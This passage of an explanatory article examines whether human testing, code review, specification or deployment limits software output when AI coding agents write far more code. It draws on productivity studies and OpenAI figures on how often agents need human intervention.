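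People can also test a random sample of changes instead of all of them. The precision of the estimated regression rate depends mainly on the sample's size and very little on the total number of changes. A team can therefore keep testing 100 changes a month while its agents go from making 1,000 to 10,000, and its estimate will be about as precise as before. However, sampling misses most regressions. If 1% of changes break something, about 100 of the 10,000 will, and a sample of 100 will catch about one of them.

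Whether sampling is responsible depends on how much harm the missed faults can do. The maker of a free game can wait for players to complain and then undo the change, but a company that processes payments can't handle lost transfers that way. Krentsel and colleagues recommend matching the effort to the risk, with inexpensive automated checks for routine changes and human attention for changes that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. A team that follows this advice needs far fewer testing hours than one that retests everything, but it first has to recognize which changes are risky. For example, a team probably would not have seen the request for discount codes as a risk to old invoices.

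### Other steps that could run out first

Testing is one of several possible limiting steps. Jellyfish, which sells software for analyzing engineering teams' work, also lists requirements, design decisions, code review, deployment and coordination between teams. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) reviews 23 publications and concludes that verification has become the limiting activity. But it counts automated analysis and formal proofs as verification, along with testing, and one of the works it reviews identifies code review as the bottleneck instead.

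Specification could limit the work before testing does, because somebody has to decide what the agents should build. A person who needs half an hour to think through and describe each request can issue 16 in an eight-hour day, and extra testers wouldn't raise that number. Specification also overlaps with testing. An owner who tries a new discount page and decides that it should also show the original price is both testing the page and specifying the next change. People would therefore still have a reason to run the software even if agents never broke anything.

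Deployment can involve a wait that extra labor can't remove. Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing software in stages, first on recorded or copied traffic, then to a small group of users and finally to everyone. Suppose a fault affects one invoice in 10,000 and the small group creates 1,000 invoices a day. The team would have to wait about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The team can test several changes in the same trial, so the wait affects how soon each change is released more than how many are released.

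Krentsel and colleagues consider human attention the scarcest resource because the owner has only so many hours. Compute, the processing power for running agents and their tests, is also finite, but a team can buy more of it or more access to models.

### Where work queues in companies

Two large studies measured how far the extra code gets toward release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

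Both studies have been in the news and are easy to confuse. The study of more than 700 firms that Ars Technica reported in October 2026 is Chen and Stratton's, as the link in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) confirms. Their data came from Jellyfish, which also publishes its own benchmark of more than 700 companies.

| Measure | Demirer and colleagues, all AI tools combined | Chen and Stratton, coding agents |
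|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many | +30% |
| Commits | +180% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +150% | +23% |
| Final output | +30% releases | No significant change in completed work items |

The columns aren't directly comparable. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect on individual developers who adopted several generations of tools, while Chen and Stratton estimated the effect on whole firms, where many employees may hardly use the agents. Chen and Stratton's data are compatible with a rise in completed work items of up to 12%. In both studies, though, the amount of code increased much more than the amount of finished software.

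Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further work, mostly by people. How well extra code can make up for a shortage of that work depends on a number σ, the elasticity of substitution. At zero, it can't make up for it at all. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is low. If code became unlimited and the later work stayed fixed, output at the next stage would grow by at most this factor:

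(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

θ measures how strongly the stage's output responds to more code. If 1% more code initially yields 0.5% more output, θ is 0.5, and with σ at 0.25 the factor is 1.26, so an infinite supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26%. This value of θ is illustrative, but the result is similar to the one from Brooks's time split, where a project would be 1.2 times as fast if coding took no time.

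None of this evidence isolates the effect of testing. The six stages in the model are lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Any testing before a release happens between these stages, and the model doesn't separate it from review, waiting and decisions about what to publish. Developers may also put more changes into each release. Demand could matter too, because Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in how much people used new apps.

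Chen and Stratton's data suggest more specifically that the delay is in code review. According to the results quoted on Slashdot, the time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49% after firms adopted agents. The share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The time to merge also includes automated tests and waiting, and reviewers may have run the program during it, so the 49% rise isn't a measure of reading time alone, much less of testing time.

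AI wrote 23.3% of the review comments. If that share applies to the period after the firms adopted agents, and people wrote all the comments before then, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%. Pull requests also rose by 23%, so people would have written about 27% more comments in total. That fits a growing review burden better than a shift from reading code to trying the software.

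### How much agents still depend on people

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI doesn't report how long checking takes, but if a person needed 2 hours to check each day of agent work, checking would take 6.2 hours of an eight-hour day.

People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, but this dependence is declining. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

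These figures can't show whether the human testing burden is rising or falling, because an intervention isn't the same as a test. A researcher who redirects an agent may have run its program, read its code or just noticed that it misunderstood the request. When an agent finishes without help, someone may still spend an hour testing the result, or nobody may test it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks and says compute may also become a more important limit, but it doesn't single out testing.

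Work can keep queuing at a later step if AI doesn't speed up that step too. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can resolve bottlenecks as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. The invoicing program's rounding rule is this kind of knowledge until somebody writes it down.

### Slower work or less testing

A team that runs out of testing time can keep its pace by accepting changes without testing them. Companies have responded to shortages in code review in different ways. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, changes waited longer before they were merged. The company that He and colleagues studied kept merging, and let many more changes through without any human review.

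Skipping a test is even easier than skipping a review, since many teams require somebody to approve a change but few record whether anyone tried it. If teams respond to a testing bottleneck by testing less, the bottleneck will never appear in figures on releases and completed work. It would show up later, as faults that users report. OpenAI's Codex team noticed its bottleneck and handed more of the testing to agents, but an owner who no longer has 20 hours a day to retest 40 features may keep accepting changes until a customer reports an error, such as an invoice that is 0.01 short.
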